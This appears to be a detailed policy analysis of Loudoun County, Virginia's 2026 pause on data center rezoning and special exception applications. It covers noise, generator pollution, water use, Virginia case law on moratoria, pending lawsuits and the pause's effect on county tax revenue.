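Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them. Tommy Turner (2026) explains in *The thousand-dollar line* that the scale subtracts about 39 decibels at 31.5 hertz. (Turner, a commentator, is not Michael Turner, the board's vice chair.) A data center can therefore meet the limit while producing a hum that people hear in their bedrooms.

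Tommy Turner found that in 2016 Loudoun considered regulating tonal noise, a hum at a particular pitch. County staff estimated that software and training would cost $1,000 but warned that such a rule "may place the County at a competitive disadvantage" in attracting data centers. The county did not adopt the rule. County officials now recognize that the existing rules are limited in dealing with low-frequency sound, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun County Reviews Zoning Updates for Data Center Noise Management* (2026).

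In neighboring Prince William County, the consultant Nelson Acoustical (2025) found low-frequency tones near homes in February 2025, especially at 90 hertz, that people could probably hear indoors. In May it could not separate the data center's sound from traffic, and the low-frequency part appeared to be within its criteria. The May slides also label a 90-hertz tone "VRE", probably the local commuter railroad, so the data center may not have been the tone's source. The consultant suggested that residents had learned to pick out the sound when it was louder. If so, their annoyance could be real even after the noise had fallen.

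In Sterling, sound readings near the Vantage campus were below the county's limit, but the noise was constant, according to *Amid 'constant' data center noise, Sterling residents also worry about health impact* (2026). Vantage said it was complying with the rules and studying ways to reduce the sound. The county set up a group to look for better ways to measure turbine noise.

Shortly before the November vote, Supervisor Kristen Umstattd raised another difficulty, the combined noise of neighboring facilities. In All Virginia News' *Loudoun Supervisor Kristen Umstattd Discusses Noise Concerns Over Data Centers* (2026), she describes a resident who feared that three nearby facilities would triple the noise. Three equal sources triple the sound energy but add only about 5 decibels, which most people would hear as somewhat louder. The resident's concern was still reasonable, because if each facility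 produced 52 decibels at her house, each would meet a 55-decibel limit, but together they would reach about 57.

JLARC counted at least 15 data centers in Virginia with noise that neighbors considered a problem, about 10 percent of those operating. Fixes are possible but slow. Residents of Brook Haven in Loudoun complained about noise in 2021, and they noticed an improvement after the data center finished its attempted solution in November 2023.

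### Diesel generators and gas turbines

Data centers' diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, as well as carbon monoxide and fine particles. In 2024 the average site had permits for 54 generators, and the state had about 8,000 in total. By the Piedmont Environmental Council's count, the state had permitted about 10,000 units at data centers in the region by 2026, including a few that are not for backup.

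Each generator runs very little. Operators told JLARC that they test each one for 10 to 30 minutes a month and for one to four hours once a year. Most reported no more than two outages per site in two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours.

Virginia Commonwealth University says most data centers run their generators about 5 percent of the time, or 440 hours a year. This seems to contradict JLARC, possibly because the two are measuring different things. A site that tested 54 generators one at a time would have at least one running for about 160 to 540 hours a year. Its neighbors could often hear and smell generators even though each one rarely ran.

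Long outages do happen. In the summer of 2025, a substation fire forced data centers in Loudoun onto diesel power, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*. Shoppers in a Walmart parking lot smelled the fumes. In the Royal Examiner's version of the article, Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council compared the noise to "planes landing constantly for over 24 hours." In July 2026, a Sterling resident said noise and fumes from a generator had forced him to leave his home, according to *Sterling Resident Says Data Center's Generators Produced Excessive Noise, Pollution* (Williams, 2026).

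JLARC concluded that the generators were a relatively small source of regional pollution. They produced less than 4 percent of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxides and no more than 0.1 percent of its carbon monoxide and fine particles. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition cites this finding in Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026) and adds that the industry is heavily regulated.

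In 2026, Damian Pitt and his colleagues at Virginia Commonwealth University mapped emissions from 138 data centers in Northern Virginia. They estimated that data centers accounted for 11 percent of nitrogen oxides from stationary sources, such as power plants. That total leaves out cars and trucks, so the estimate does not contradict JLARC's 4 percent. Both studies found that data centers' emissions of nitrogen oxides had more than doubled since 2015 and that their carbon monoxide emissions had roughly tripled. JLARC found a fivefold increase in fine particles, while the university found an increase of only about 2.4-fold.

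The university's main concern is how much more the permits allow data centers to emit than they do now. Data centers emit only 4 to 7 percent of their permitted total, though some sites already emit 30 percent or more. If all of them reached their limits, they would produce a third of the region's nitrogen oxides. JLARC's worst case is almost identical, with data centers adding 9,000 tons to about 18,000 from all other sources. Reaching that level would take a long regional outage or a decision to use the generators to support the grid. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy allowed a grid operator to ask data centers to run their generators during a winter storm.

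JLARC could not say whether the generators harmed people living close by, because the state measured air quality only for the region. The Virginia Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), which issues the air permits, has since put sensors around Data Center Alley. Its *Data Center Air Quality Analysis* (2026) covers March to early August. At every site, 98 percent of the hourly nitrogen dioxide readings were below 20 parts per billion. The federal limit is 100, but the comparison is rough because that limit applies to each day's worst hour, averaged over three years. The highest readings came from Dulles Airport. Average carbon monoxide was 0.1 to 0.2 parts per million, compared with an hourly limit of 35. Fine particles were also below federal standards in the early data, according to Envirotech Online.

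The sensors are not accurate enough for enforcement, and one sensor at Broad Run High School tracked the official nitrogen dioxide monitor poorly. But the official monitor also showed low levels, so the general result is probably right. It is good evidence against a constant, serious pollution problem across Data Center Alley, though weaker evidence about short bursts of exhaust beside a particular house.

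The Vantage campus is a different case because its gas turbines run all the time. In March 2026 the Piedmont Environmental Council published a study it had commissioned, which estimated health damage of $53 million to $99 million a year. The damage would include 17 to 33 early deaths over five years among more than 2.5 million people, according to the council's *Clouds of Data and Pollution*.

The study assumes the campus emits the maximum its permit allows, so its estimate is best treated as an upper limit. Turbines in constant use should come closer to their permitted maximum than backup generators do. DEQ published its own report on the campus in April. The council, in its response to that report, acknowledged that DEQ saw the study differently but still wanted the state to model the combined effect of many such sites.

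### Water

Data centers' water use varies widely because some cool their equipment by evaporating water, which then has to be replaced, while others recirculate nearly all their water or use only air. JLARC found that most used no more water than a large office building, which uses about 6.7 million gallons a year. But 11 buildings each used more than 50 million gallons in 2023, and one used 243 million. The industry's total was 2.1 billion gallons, less than 0.5 percent of the state's withdrawals.

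Annual totals don't show that data centers consume the most water in summer, when people are watering their lawns and the river is lowest. ICPRB used records from Loudoun Water and Prince William Water to estimate consumptive use, meaning water that does not return to the river. It estimated that data centers in the Washington area consume about 4 million gallons on an average day and about 15 million on the busiest day. They account for 1 percent of the area's withdrawals but 9 percent of its annual consumptive use, and up to 12 percent in summer.

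*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, found that a large data center with evaporative cooling can need more than a million gallons of water on a hot day. The local utility has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for that peak, so part of their capacity goes unused for much of the year.

Loudoun reduces the demand for drinking water by supplying data centers with reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater. Loudoun Water delivered more than 750 million gallons of it to customers in 2025. ICPRB warns that this does not solve the whole problem, because reclaimed water that evaporates in a cooling tower also does not return to the river.

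Loudoun Water's *Data Centers and Impacts of Water Supply* says the utility's reclaimed water system and its plan to store water in quarries have kept it ahead of growth. Current figures support this, and JLARC also called the industry's water use sustainable. But ICPRB's middle forecast for 2050 is 22 million gallons on an average day and more than 80 million at the peak, which could strain the region's supply in a drought. That forecast depends heavily on the cooling systems companies choose. Air cooling saves water but often uses more electricity.

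### Land and buildings near homes

JLARC concluded that data centers are industrial buildings and largely unsuitable next to homes, but 29 percent of Virginia's operating sites were within 200 feet of residential land in 2024. More than 60 percent were over 500 feet away. One resident called a nearby data center "a giant monolith in the wrong place". JLARC expected such conflicts to increase as companies ran out of better land and built taller data centers.

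Construction can disturb neighbors for years. One building takes 12 to 18 months to build, but a large campus can take as long as seven years. JLARC heard complaints about noise, damaged roads and trucks that blocked school buses.

Homeowners often fear that a nearby data center will lower the value of their house. JLARC found no evidence that this happens. Almost none of the neighborhood representatives, assessors and real estate agents it interviewed had noticed lower prices or slower sales. But a modest effect might not show up in interviews, and several people thought the shortage of homes in Northern Virginia was keeping buyers from being choosy.

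Data center developers can also outbid homebuilders and other businesses for land. Amazon paid about $3.8 million an acre for the university campus in Ashburn. At ten townhouses to the acre, a homebuilder paying that price would spend $385,000 on land for each house. The price included existing buildings, so it overstates the cost of bare land. The sale makes the complaint plausible, but it can't show by itself how many homes or shops the county has lost.

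### What new zoning standards could change

The county can do most about noise and closeness to homes, because both depend on a data center's location and design. It could require greater distances from homes, a noise forecast before construction and noise limits that cover low frequencies. JLARC recommended all three in some form, but in 2024 some local governments were unsure whether state law let them require noise forecasts or set low-frequency limits. New standards would also help people who already live beside a data center less.

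Supervisors would also have to apply the standards consistently. JLARC describes two Loudoun projects that the board had earlier approved against staff advice. One was in an area where the comprehensive plan did not support data centers, and the other exceeded the limits on height and floor area near homes.

The county can influence where a company puts turbines and whether a project that needs a lot of water goes ahead, but the Virginia Department of Environmental Quality sets the emission limits and decides how much water utilities can take from rivers. The Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin notes that the existing rules on consumptive use usually don't cover data centers supplied by a utility, and a zoning ordinance cannot change that.

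Zoning affects electricity bills less than it affects the other harms. State and federal regulators decide how utilities divide their costs among customers, and energy prices depend on demand across PJM's region. JLARC's analysis suggests that Loudoun households could still pay more for power if the county turned away a data center and the company built it elsewhere in the region, such as in Ohio.

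## Can a Virginia county lawfully pause applications?

In a notice from early 2024 (March, according to the anonymous Compute Law Blog), Loudoun County told residents that it could not impose a moratorium. The county explained that Virginia law requires the board to consider each rezoning or special exception on its merits, so the board cannot refuse all data centers without looking at the individual projects.

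County Attorney Leo Rogers gave the supervisors similar advice in July 2026. Venable reports that he told them moratoria are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances and that the state's Supreme Court had found them generally impermissible. The board still adopted a moratorium four months later.

Whether Loudoun County had the power to pause applications is unsettled. The Supreme Court of Virginia struck down a broader moratorium in 1975 but declined to rule on the kind of pause Loudoun has adopted.

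### How the board came to adopt one

The July motion included a request for a legal analysis from the County Attorney's Office by September 15, according to w.media. The board dropped site plans from the proposal after Rogers warned that a pause probably could not apply to them, which is the best clue to the board's legal reasoning.

That change did not address the 2024 notice, which was about rezonings and special exceptions, the same types of applications the board has now suspended.

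The notice ruled out a "blanket prohibition against approval" of data centers. To reconcile that with the pause, the county has to distinguish between refusing applications and postponing them. Under the pause, every applicant should still get a staff review, hearings and a vote after September 2027. The difference is real, but it helps the county only if Virginia law lets a board postpone a whole class of applications.

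### Why the county needs the state's permission

Under Dillon's Rule, a Virginia county has few powers beyond those that the legislature has expressly granted and those that the grants fairly imply. Loudoun therefore needs a law that allows the pause, even if no law forbids it. Maryland, by contrast, gives its counties home-rule authority, which lets them make many decisions without asking the state.

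In 1969, a state commission recommended that Virginia's new constitution reverse Dillon's Rule for cities and some counties. The legislature rejected the idea, and the constitution that took effect in 1971 left the rule in place.

State law lets counties zone land, require special exceptions and amend their rules, but it does not clearly let them stop taking or processing applications while they do so. In August 2026, Prince William County supervisor Kenny Boddye asked state leaders to give localities explicit authority to defer decisions on data centers and similar projects while officials study their effects (Kiser, 2026, *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects*). His request suggests that any existing authority is only implied.

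The U.S. Constitution is a smaller obstacle. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the U.S. Supreme Court called moratoria "an essential tool of successful development" (quoted in Owens, *Land Use Law in North Carolina*, 2023) and ruled that a 32-month building freeze was not automatically a taking of property that the government must pay for. A company would therefore have trouble arguing that a one-year delay is unconstitutional in itself. It would do better to argue that Virginia never gave Loudoun the power to impose a moratorium.

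### The Fairfax moratorium

The leading Virginia case is the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Bd. of Sup'rs of Fairfax Cty. v. Horne* (1975). On January 7, 1974, Fairfax County, Loudoun's neighbor, adopted an emergency ordinance, citing "unprecedented and rapid growth". The county stopped accepting rezoning requests, special exceptions, site plans and preliminary subdivision plats, which show how an owner intends to divide land into lots. The freeze was to last until June 30, 1975, when Fairfax expected to finish a new zoning map.

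Fairfax wanted to prevent a "race of diligence", in which landowners would hurry to get projects approved before stricter rules took effect. Loudoun's supervisors face a similar problem while they rewrite their standards. In March 1974 Fairfax readopted the ordinance, this time following the normal procedure for a zoning law.

Several landowners then submitted site plans or plats that fit the existing zoning. Officials rejected them solely because of the moratorium, and the landowners sued. The evidence at trial did not help the county's case. The public had known for 11 months that a freeze was possible, but filings had not risen significantly. Staff had also accepted 107 late applications under their own guidelines while rejecting 45 others. The trial judge ruled for the landowners in August 1974, and the Supreme Court affirmed the next year.

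The justices began with Dillon's Rule, under which Fairfax could not rely on a general power to protect public welfare and needed a statute authorizing the pause. The subdivision laws conflicted with a pause, because they required prompt action and let an owner go to court if officials had not decided on a plat within 60 days. The zoning laws listed many things a county could put in an ordinance, including temporary rules for newly annexed land, and the justices considered it significant that the list did not include a temporary ban on filing site plans.

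The justices also relied on the difference between administrative and legislative decisions. A court can order officials to approve a site plan that meets the written rules, which is an administrative decision, but it will not overturn a legislative zoning decision if its reasonableness is "fairly debatable". The justices concluded that only the legislature could change the balance between property rights and public welfare by allowing such a freeze.

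The court's ruling covers site plans and plats. The appeal did not concern the ban on rezonings and special exceptions, so the court assumed "without deciding" that the ban was valid. Loudoun's pause applies only to rezoning and special exception applications, which is its best legal protection and probably why the board narrowed it.

But that assumption was not a ruling, and much of the court's reasoning would also apply to rezonings. The justices found no statute that let a county suspend site plans, and a data center company could argue that none lets a county suspend rezonings either. The county would answer that the board has wide discretion over legislative applications and that the 60-day rule for plats does not apply to them. Loudoun's case is clearly stronger than Fairfax's was, but the county could still lose.

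### The water-shortage exception

Rogers told the supervisors that moratoria were legal in narrow circumstances and gave the example of Virginia Beach, which had delayed building permits during a water crisis. A water shortage gives a local government a reason to stop construction that is unrelated to rewriting its rules, because new buildings would make the shortage worse.

Loudoun's nearest equivalent is the strained power grid, which supervisors have cited when denying projects. But Dominion Energy already handles the shortage of grid capacity by making new customers wait, so the county would have to explain why it also needs to stop holding hearings.

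An emergency is also harder to argue because the pause lets approved projects continue, and those projects will draw power from the same grid. The Virginia Beach example therefore probably does not apply to Loudoun's pause.

### Temporary zoning as an alternative

Two years after the Fairfax decision, the Supreme Court of Virginia considered a different way to control growth while a county writes its plan, in *Matthews v. Bd. of Zon. App. of Greene Cty* (1977). Greene County, a rural county of about 5,200 people, had adopted an interim zoning ordinance in March 1974 that would last no more than a year. The ordinance put all the land outside the county's one town in a single district and allowed one home per two acres.

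Bennett Matthews wanted to build 348 homes on 111 acres. The county had approved his preliminary plat four days before it adopted the ordinance. In August it rejected his final plat because the lots were too small. Matthews argued that, after the Fairfax case, an interim ordinance was void unless a statute expressly authorized it.

The justices disagreed. Fairfax had suspended its rules, while Greene had put new ones in place. A county can adopt temporary rules under its ordinary zoning power if they would also be valid as permanent rules. But Greene replaced its single district with eight within a year, and the justices saw that contrast as evidence that the interim ordinance was arbitrary.

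Loudoun's board could have tried something similar, such as a temporary ordinance that required data centers to stand farther from homes and applied to every new proposal until Phase 2 was complete. Adopting it would have required public notice, a Planning Commission review and hearings. The board instead passed a resolution that stops work on applications and leaves the current rules in place, which looks more like Fairfax's suspension than Greene's zoning.

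The county's use of a resolution could itself create a legal problem. Virginia's basic zoning statute gives localities the power to regulate land "by ordinance", as Compute Law Blog points out, and a challenger could argue that a resolution can't suspend procedures that an ordinance created. Virginia judges have recently been strict about zoning procedure. In March 2026 the state's Court of Appeals ruled against Prince William County's supervisors over the public notice for a December 2023 vote to rezone land for data centers, according to The Washington Times (2026). The court rejected the county's argument that many residents had found out about the meeting and attended it anyway.

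That case was about an approval, and the rules on advertising a rezoning may not apply to a pause. Loudoun could also argue that it has not changed any zoning rule and that the board has only decided when it will do its own work. The question would then be how long the law lets the board take.

### Does the law already allow twelve months?

Section 15.2-2286 of the Virginia Code sets a time limit for requests to amend a county's zoning ordinance or zoning map. The board must decide within a reasonable time, and within 12 months at most, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer or withdraws the request.

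The pause also lasts 12 months. The match may be deliberate, but it is unclear whether the county relied on this section. If it did, it could argue that the board is only using time the law already allows. That argument works only for some applications, depending on when the company filed. The dates below assume that the county keeps accepting applications, that the law's 12 months start on the day of filing, and that the applicant has not agreed to any extension.

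| Rezoning request filed | Twelve-month limit | Position when the pause ends on September 15, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2026 | March 15, 2027 | Six months overdue |
| September 15, 2026 | September 15, 2027 | Due that day |
| October 15, 2026 | October 15, 2027 | One month left |
| January 15, 2027 | January 15, 2028 | Four months left |
| August 15, 2027 | August 15, 2028 | Eleven months left |

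The argument fails for a company that applied before September 15, 2026, because the 12 months for deciding its application will run out during the pause. For the oldest pending applications, either the owners agreed to extensions or the county had already missed its deadline when the pause began. An owner who agreed to an extension might try to withdraw that consent and demand a vote.

For a company that applied in October 2026, the pause fits within the limit but would leave the county one month to complete a staff review and two public hearings. Given the backlog that ServerNews describes, the county would probably miss the deadline unless the company agreed to wait.

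Companies that file late in the pause have little ground for complaint under this section, since most of their 12 months will fall after the pause ends. They would have more if the county refused to accept new applications, because the 12 months might then never start. Loudoun would then have a ban on filing, as Fairfax did, instead of a delay within the legal limit. The county therefore has a good legal reason to keep accepting applications even while nobody works on them.

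Even where the dates fit, a court might not accept the argument. The 12 months are an upper limit on a reasonable time to decide a particular request, so a judge could still find it unreasonable to delay a simple application for a year because the county is busy with something else, particularly if staff had already finished reviewing it.

The section also applies only to changes in the ordinance or the map, such as rezonings. Most new data centers in Loudoun need a special exception, which changes neither. For those projects, the county cannot rely on the section to take 12 months to decide, and the company cannot enforce that period as a deadline. The company would need another legal basis for arguing that the delay is too long.

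### Vested rights and pending applications

A company may also claim a vested right under Section 15.2-2307 of the Virginia Code. The owner must show that the government took a significant action allowing a specific project, such as approving a site plan, a special exception or a rezoning with proffers for that use. The owner must also have relied on that action in good faith and spent substantial money, or taken on extensive obligations, to pursue the project.

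Filing an application does not meet this test. A company may have spent millions of dollars on land and engineering for a proposed rezoning, but it had no approval to rely on when it spent that money. Most of the 33 affected applications are therefore unlikely to carry vested rights, unless an earlier approval already covers the project.

The difficult cases involve a company with an approved campus but no separate approval for its substation. If the original approval included the substation, the company has a strong claim. If the substation needs its own special exception, the county can say it never approved one. The company would answer that a data center is useless without power and that the board must have expected the campus to have some. The result would probably depend on the wording of the original approval.

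Stafford County, farther south, was more cautious than Loudoun. In June 2026 its planning director, Michael Zuraf, and other county leaders concluded that they could not legally halt 11 data center applications already under review. They thought a halt could bring challenges over vested rights and due process, according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications as State Budget Fight Looms* (2026).

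The worry about vested rights seems overstated for owners who have no approval yet. Due process, the right to fair treatment under known procedures, is a more plausible ground for a challenge, because these owners applied under a procedure that the county would then halt. Although Stafford's view does not bind Loudoun, Stafford officials were considering pending legislative and administrative work under the same Virginia statutes and decided the risk was too high.

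Stafford also had less to gain from a pause. It adopted stricter standards for data centers in 2025 and has received no new applications since September of that year.

### Who controls substations

The board's zoning power over an individual substation is more legally secure. The county can object to the route of the high-voltage lines that connect to the substation, but it has no zoning power over them, because under state law the State Corporation Commission's approval of a line also satisfies local zoning.

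In September 2026, the board denied a special exception for the Tech Park at Dulles substation and announced its opposition to the Valley North transmission line, according to county statements cited by Voltgrid News. The denial blocked the substation, but the board cannot block the transmission line by objecting to it.

Supervisors worried that the substation would attract more large power users and create a need for more transmission lines. They emphasized that the substation was not a "grid reliability" project, meaning the regional grid did not need it to keep operating. The November resolution uses the same distinction for its possible exceptions.

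Shortly before voting on the pause, the supervisors discussed whether the state could overrule them on substations. All Virginia News' *Loudoun Supervisors Examine Authority Over Substation Projects* (2026) reports that the State Corporation Commission cannot. The outlet is not a strong source, since its companion article, *Loudoun Supervisor Details Substation Zoning Process and State Authority Limits* (2026), mistakenly lists ten members for the nine-member board.

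Still, other counties' practice supports the conclusion. In December 2025, Fairfax adopted zoning standards that require larger setbacks, stronger screening, and noise studies near homes for substations. It still allows them by right in industrial areas, according to Fairfax County's *Board of Supervisors Approves Electrical Substation Zoning Amendment* (2025). Venable describes the new standards as part of a wider change in Northern Virginia, where counties used to treat substations as routine utility uses and sometimes approved them with little discretion.

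The board can reject one substation after a hearing, but that does not prove it can suspend all substation applications, so substations raise the same doubts as data centers. The reliability exception should help the county, because without it a utility could argue that the pause endangered service to homes and businesses outside the data center industry.

### The industry's warning and the first lawsuits

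In November, the Data Center Coalition warned the board mainly about uncertainty and the risk of lawsuits. Its concern about uncertainty is reasonable because a company buys land and arranges for power years before a data center opens, and it needs some confidence that the county will still be taking applications when the design is ready.

The one supervisor who voted against the July motion could not imagine the county adopting a pause without being sued, ServerNews reported at the time. The supervisors also received threatening letters before the November vote. The industry's warnings about lawsuits are partly a bargaining tactic, but two companies have shown that they are willing to sue over related decisions.

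Quantum Park LLC wants $184 million because the board refused on October 20 to let it expand the area where it could build on an approved campus along Loudoun County Parkway. The vote was 7-2, with Kristen Umstattd and Caleb Kershner opposed. Sylvia Glass's motion to deny the request cited the comprehensive plan and the strain a new substation would put on the grid. Ox LLC wants $160 million over what appears to be a substation near Old Ox Road that the board denied on September 15.

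Voltgrid News gives the total as $334 million, but the two amounts add up to $344 million. Umstattd told constituents that paying both claims in full would equal a 20 percent increase in their real estate tax bills. No court has ruled on either claim. *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (Key, 2026) also reported both suits on December 4.

Neither company is challenging the pause, and no suit over it appears to have become public by early December 2026. The denials should be easier for the county to defend than the pause. The board considered each project separately and gave reasons, as its 2024 notice said it must, and courts give such decisions considerable deference. Courts would have less reason to defer on the pause, because the main dispute would be whether the board had the power to impose it.

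Umstattd expects more litigation. She told constituents that, after the vote, a lawyer for several data companies requested all of the board's emails about data centers. She took this as a sign that others were seriously considering lawsuits. That is her inference, but lawyers often request public records before deciding whether to sue.

The county has publicly told the industry that it needs time to finish its rules. That explains why the supervisors want a pause, but a judge would also ask what authority they have to impose one. The county's best reply is probably that the pause covers only decisions that belong to the board, that it will end in September 2027, and that every applicant will still get a hearing.

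### What a lawsuit over the pause could achieve

Developers elsewhere in the country have accused local officials of exceeding their authority and violating due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. Dillon's Rule makes the claim about authority the strongest in Virginia. An equal protection claim would be harder to win because the county would normally need only a rational reason to treat data centers differently from other buildings, and their demand for electricity is an obvious one.

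If a company won, the court would probably order the county to resume processing applications. In the Fairfax case, the trial judge ordered officials to accept site plans and plats and process them promptly. That order was valuable to the landowners because officials had to approve any plan that met the rules. A data center company that needs a rezoning or special exception has no such guarantee. Even after it won in court, the supervisors it had sued could reject its application a few months later.

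Compensation would be harder to win. Quantum Park and Ox can point to a project that the board rejected, but a company with a frozen application would have to show what the delay had cost it, even though the board might have rejected its project anyway.

The county also benefits from how long a lawsuit takes. The judge in the Fairfax case ruled about seven months after the moratorium began. At that speed, a company that sued in January 2027 would get a decision around August, a month before the pause ends, and the county could appeal. A judge could act sooner by issuing a temporary order, but the company would have to show that it needed one.

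A lawsuit therefore makes the most sense for a company whose application has already passed the 12-month limit, or for one that would lose a lot by waiting until late 2027. The industry would have a stronger reason to sue if the board extended the pause, because many more rezoning requests would then pass the limit and the county could no longer argue that the pause was only for a year.

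## What could the pause cost the county's budget?

The pause will probably cost the county little in fiscal 2027 (July 2026 to June 2027) or fiscal 2028. Existing data centers will keep paying tax, and approved ones can still open. The larger losses would come around 2030, when some of the delayed projects would have started paying tax. The freeze on substations could reduce revenue sooner if it leaves approved buildings without power for the equipment the county taxes.

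### How the county taxes a data center

Virginia localities mainly collect two taxes from data centers, a real estate tax on the land and building and a personal property tax on the computer equipment inside, according to *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026). The analysis comes from The Commonwealth Institute, a policy group that wants the industry to pay more to the state.

For 2026, the county taxes data center buildings at the same rate as homes, $0.805 per $100 of assessed value, and data center equipment at $4.15 per $100 (Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*). Equipment therefore yields about five times as much tax as a building with the same assessed value.

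Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, told WUSA9 that the equipment tax was the biggest part of data center revenue. A rough calculation supports him. The county's data center real estate was worth $42.3 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County*. At the current tax rate, that would yield about $340 million. In his September 2025 presentation, *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, Rizer put total data center revenue at $1 billion. Equipment probably supplied most of the remaining two thirds.

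Equipment loses value quickly, and the tax on it falls too. By March 1 each year, companies report the equipment they had in the county on January 1 and its original cost, including shipping and installation. The county taxes a percentage of that cost. Under the schedule that took effect in 2026, the taxable share is 60% in the first year, 45% in the second, 30% in the third, 15% in the fourth, 10% in the fifth and 5% after that, according to the tax consultancy DMA.

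The previous percentages were 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Robert Wertz, the county's commissioner of the revenue, changed them after a study of how well they matched market values (Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*). The new schedule brings in more tax during a server's first two years and less in its fourth, so the county now depends a little more on recent purchases.

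### One building over five years

The table is based on a hypothetical 250,000-square-foot data center with land and building assessed at $200 million. The company installs $400 million of equipment just before January 1 of the first year. Both amounts are invented, but the assessed value of $800 per square foot lies between two recent county averages, $609 and $858. The 2026 tax rates and the real estate value stay constant. In the last column, the company replaces all its equipment at the same cost just before the fourth year.

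| Year | Share of equipment cost taxed | Equipment tax | Real estate tax | Total tax | Total tax with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $9.96 million | $1.61 million | $11.57 million | $11.57 million |
| 2 | 45% | $7.47 million | $1.61 million | $9.08 million | $9.08 million |
| 3 | 30% | $4.98 million | $1.61 million | $6.59 million | $6.59 million |
| 4 | 15% | $2.49 million | $1.61 million | $4.10 million | $11.57 million |
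| 5 | 10% | $1.66 million | $1.61 million | $3.27 million | $9.08 million |
| Five years | | $26.56 million | $8.05 million | $34.61 million | $47.89 million |

Without new equipment, the building's annual tax falls by more than 70 percent in four years. Replacing the equipment adds $13 million to the five-year total. The county's revenue therefore depends on how often companies buy servers as well as how many data centers they build. Neighboring Prince William County's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022) found that companies seemed to be taking longer to equip their buildings and keeping the equipment longer, both of which hold revenue down.

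### What the 38 and 40 percent figures measure

The county expects nearly $1.3 billion from data centers in fiscal 2027. The Commonwealth Institute says this is 40 percent of the general fund, which pays for most everyday services. The sum is about 24 percent of the full $5.4 billion budget, not 40 percent of all revenue, as ServerNews reports. The Commonwealth Institute attributes the whole sum to personal property taxes, but it almost certainly includes real estate tax as well.

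FOX 5 DC reported that data centers make up 38 percent of the county's tax base, the total value of the property it can tax. The figure appears to be the industry's share of general fund revenue instead. Rizer's presentation labels it that way, and County Administrator Tim Hemstreet described it the same way when he proposed the fiscal 2026 budget.

Other sources give different shares. *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a review by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, puts data centers' share of local taxes at 45 percent. In *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, the lawyer Hans Bader reproduces a county statement that data centers generate almost half of property tax revenue. These figures are compatible because they are shares of different totals.

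| Data centers' share | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | Taxable real estate value, 2025 | Calculated from Data Center Frontier |
| 38% | General fund revenue, fiscal 2026 | Rizer |
| 40% | General fund revenue, fiscal 2027 | The Commonwealth Institute |
| 45% | Local taxes, fiscal 2027 | Loudoun Coalition |
| Almost half | Property tax revenue, about fiscal 2026 | County statement in Bader |

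The industry's share of revenue is much larger than its share of real estate value because the county taxes equipment separately and at a higher rate. The 40 percent figure is the most useful one for the budget.

### What the money has paid for

Rizer credits data center revenue with helping the county build 32 schools, including a $144 million high school, and expand its parks, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. The county also used the money to buy Oak Hill, President James Monroe's 1,200-acre estate, for a proposed state park.

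Households have had tax cuts too. The vehicle tax rate fell from $4.15 to $3.09 per $100 in 2026, and the county dropped its $25 vehicle license fee, Columbia Gorge News reports. The tax rate is due to fall to $2.94 in 2027.

The county's real estate tax rate has fallen from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805. Rizer calculates that the 48-cent cut saves the owner of an average home, assessed at $735,800, about $3,531 a year. Data centers account for only part of that saving, because home values rose over the same period, which would have let the county lower its rate somewhat anyway.

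The county has also estimated that without data centers the rate would probably be more than $1. On the same home, the difference between $1 and today's rate of $0.805 is about $1,435 a year. This is the better figure to use because it compares today's rate with what the rate might be without data centers, but it is a minimum because the county's estimate is more than $1.

Homeowners' tax bills can rise even when the tax rate falls, because bills also depend on home values. Higher values were due to add about $141 to the average homeowner's bill in 2026, with the rate unchanged.

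Rizer says data centers pay the county $26 in tax for every $1 it spends on services to them, and that they occupy less than 3 percent of its land. A ratio that high is plausible because data centers add no students to the county's schools. The ratio leaves out costs outside the county budget, such as higher electricity bills.

### When the pause would affect revenue

In May 2026 Rizer said the county had 53 million square feet of data centers built and another 44 million under development. If most of the space under development opens, revenue could keep rising well after the pause ends in September 2027. But Rizer did not say how much of that space was fully approved, so some of it may still need the board's approval.

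Even without the pause, newly proposed data centers would not have paid much tax for years. The board's review takes two to three years and construction takes 12 to 18 months, so a company that applied in January 2027 would probably have opened its data center in 2030 or 2031. A one-year delay moves that to 2031 or 2032.

The county would lose roughly one year of tax from each delayed project. In the example above, the building pays an average of $6.9 million a year without replacement and $9.6 million with it. Of the 33 applications affected by the pause, 20 include a data center. If each of those 20 were for one such building and the board would have approved them all, the county would lose about $140 million to $190 million, spread over several budgets. This range is only a rough guide, because some applications cover several buildings and the board would probably reject others. The loss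 would be much larger if companies canceled their projects instead of delaying them.

The freeze on substations could have an earlier effect. The owner of a finished building without power pays real estate tax but has little reason to fill the building with servers. In the example, the county would collect $1.61 million that year instead of $11.57 million.

The county has overestimated its revenue before, because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to grid problems (DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*). Its estimate for the next year was more cautious and turned out too low.

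### What a 10 percent fall would cost homeowners

A 10 percent fall in data center revenue would leave the county $130 million short. In the fiscal 2026 budget, one cent on the real estate tax rate was worth $17.3 million, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The Loudoun Coalition reports that taxable real estate grew by 12 percent in 2026, so a cent should now bring in about $19.4 million.

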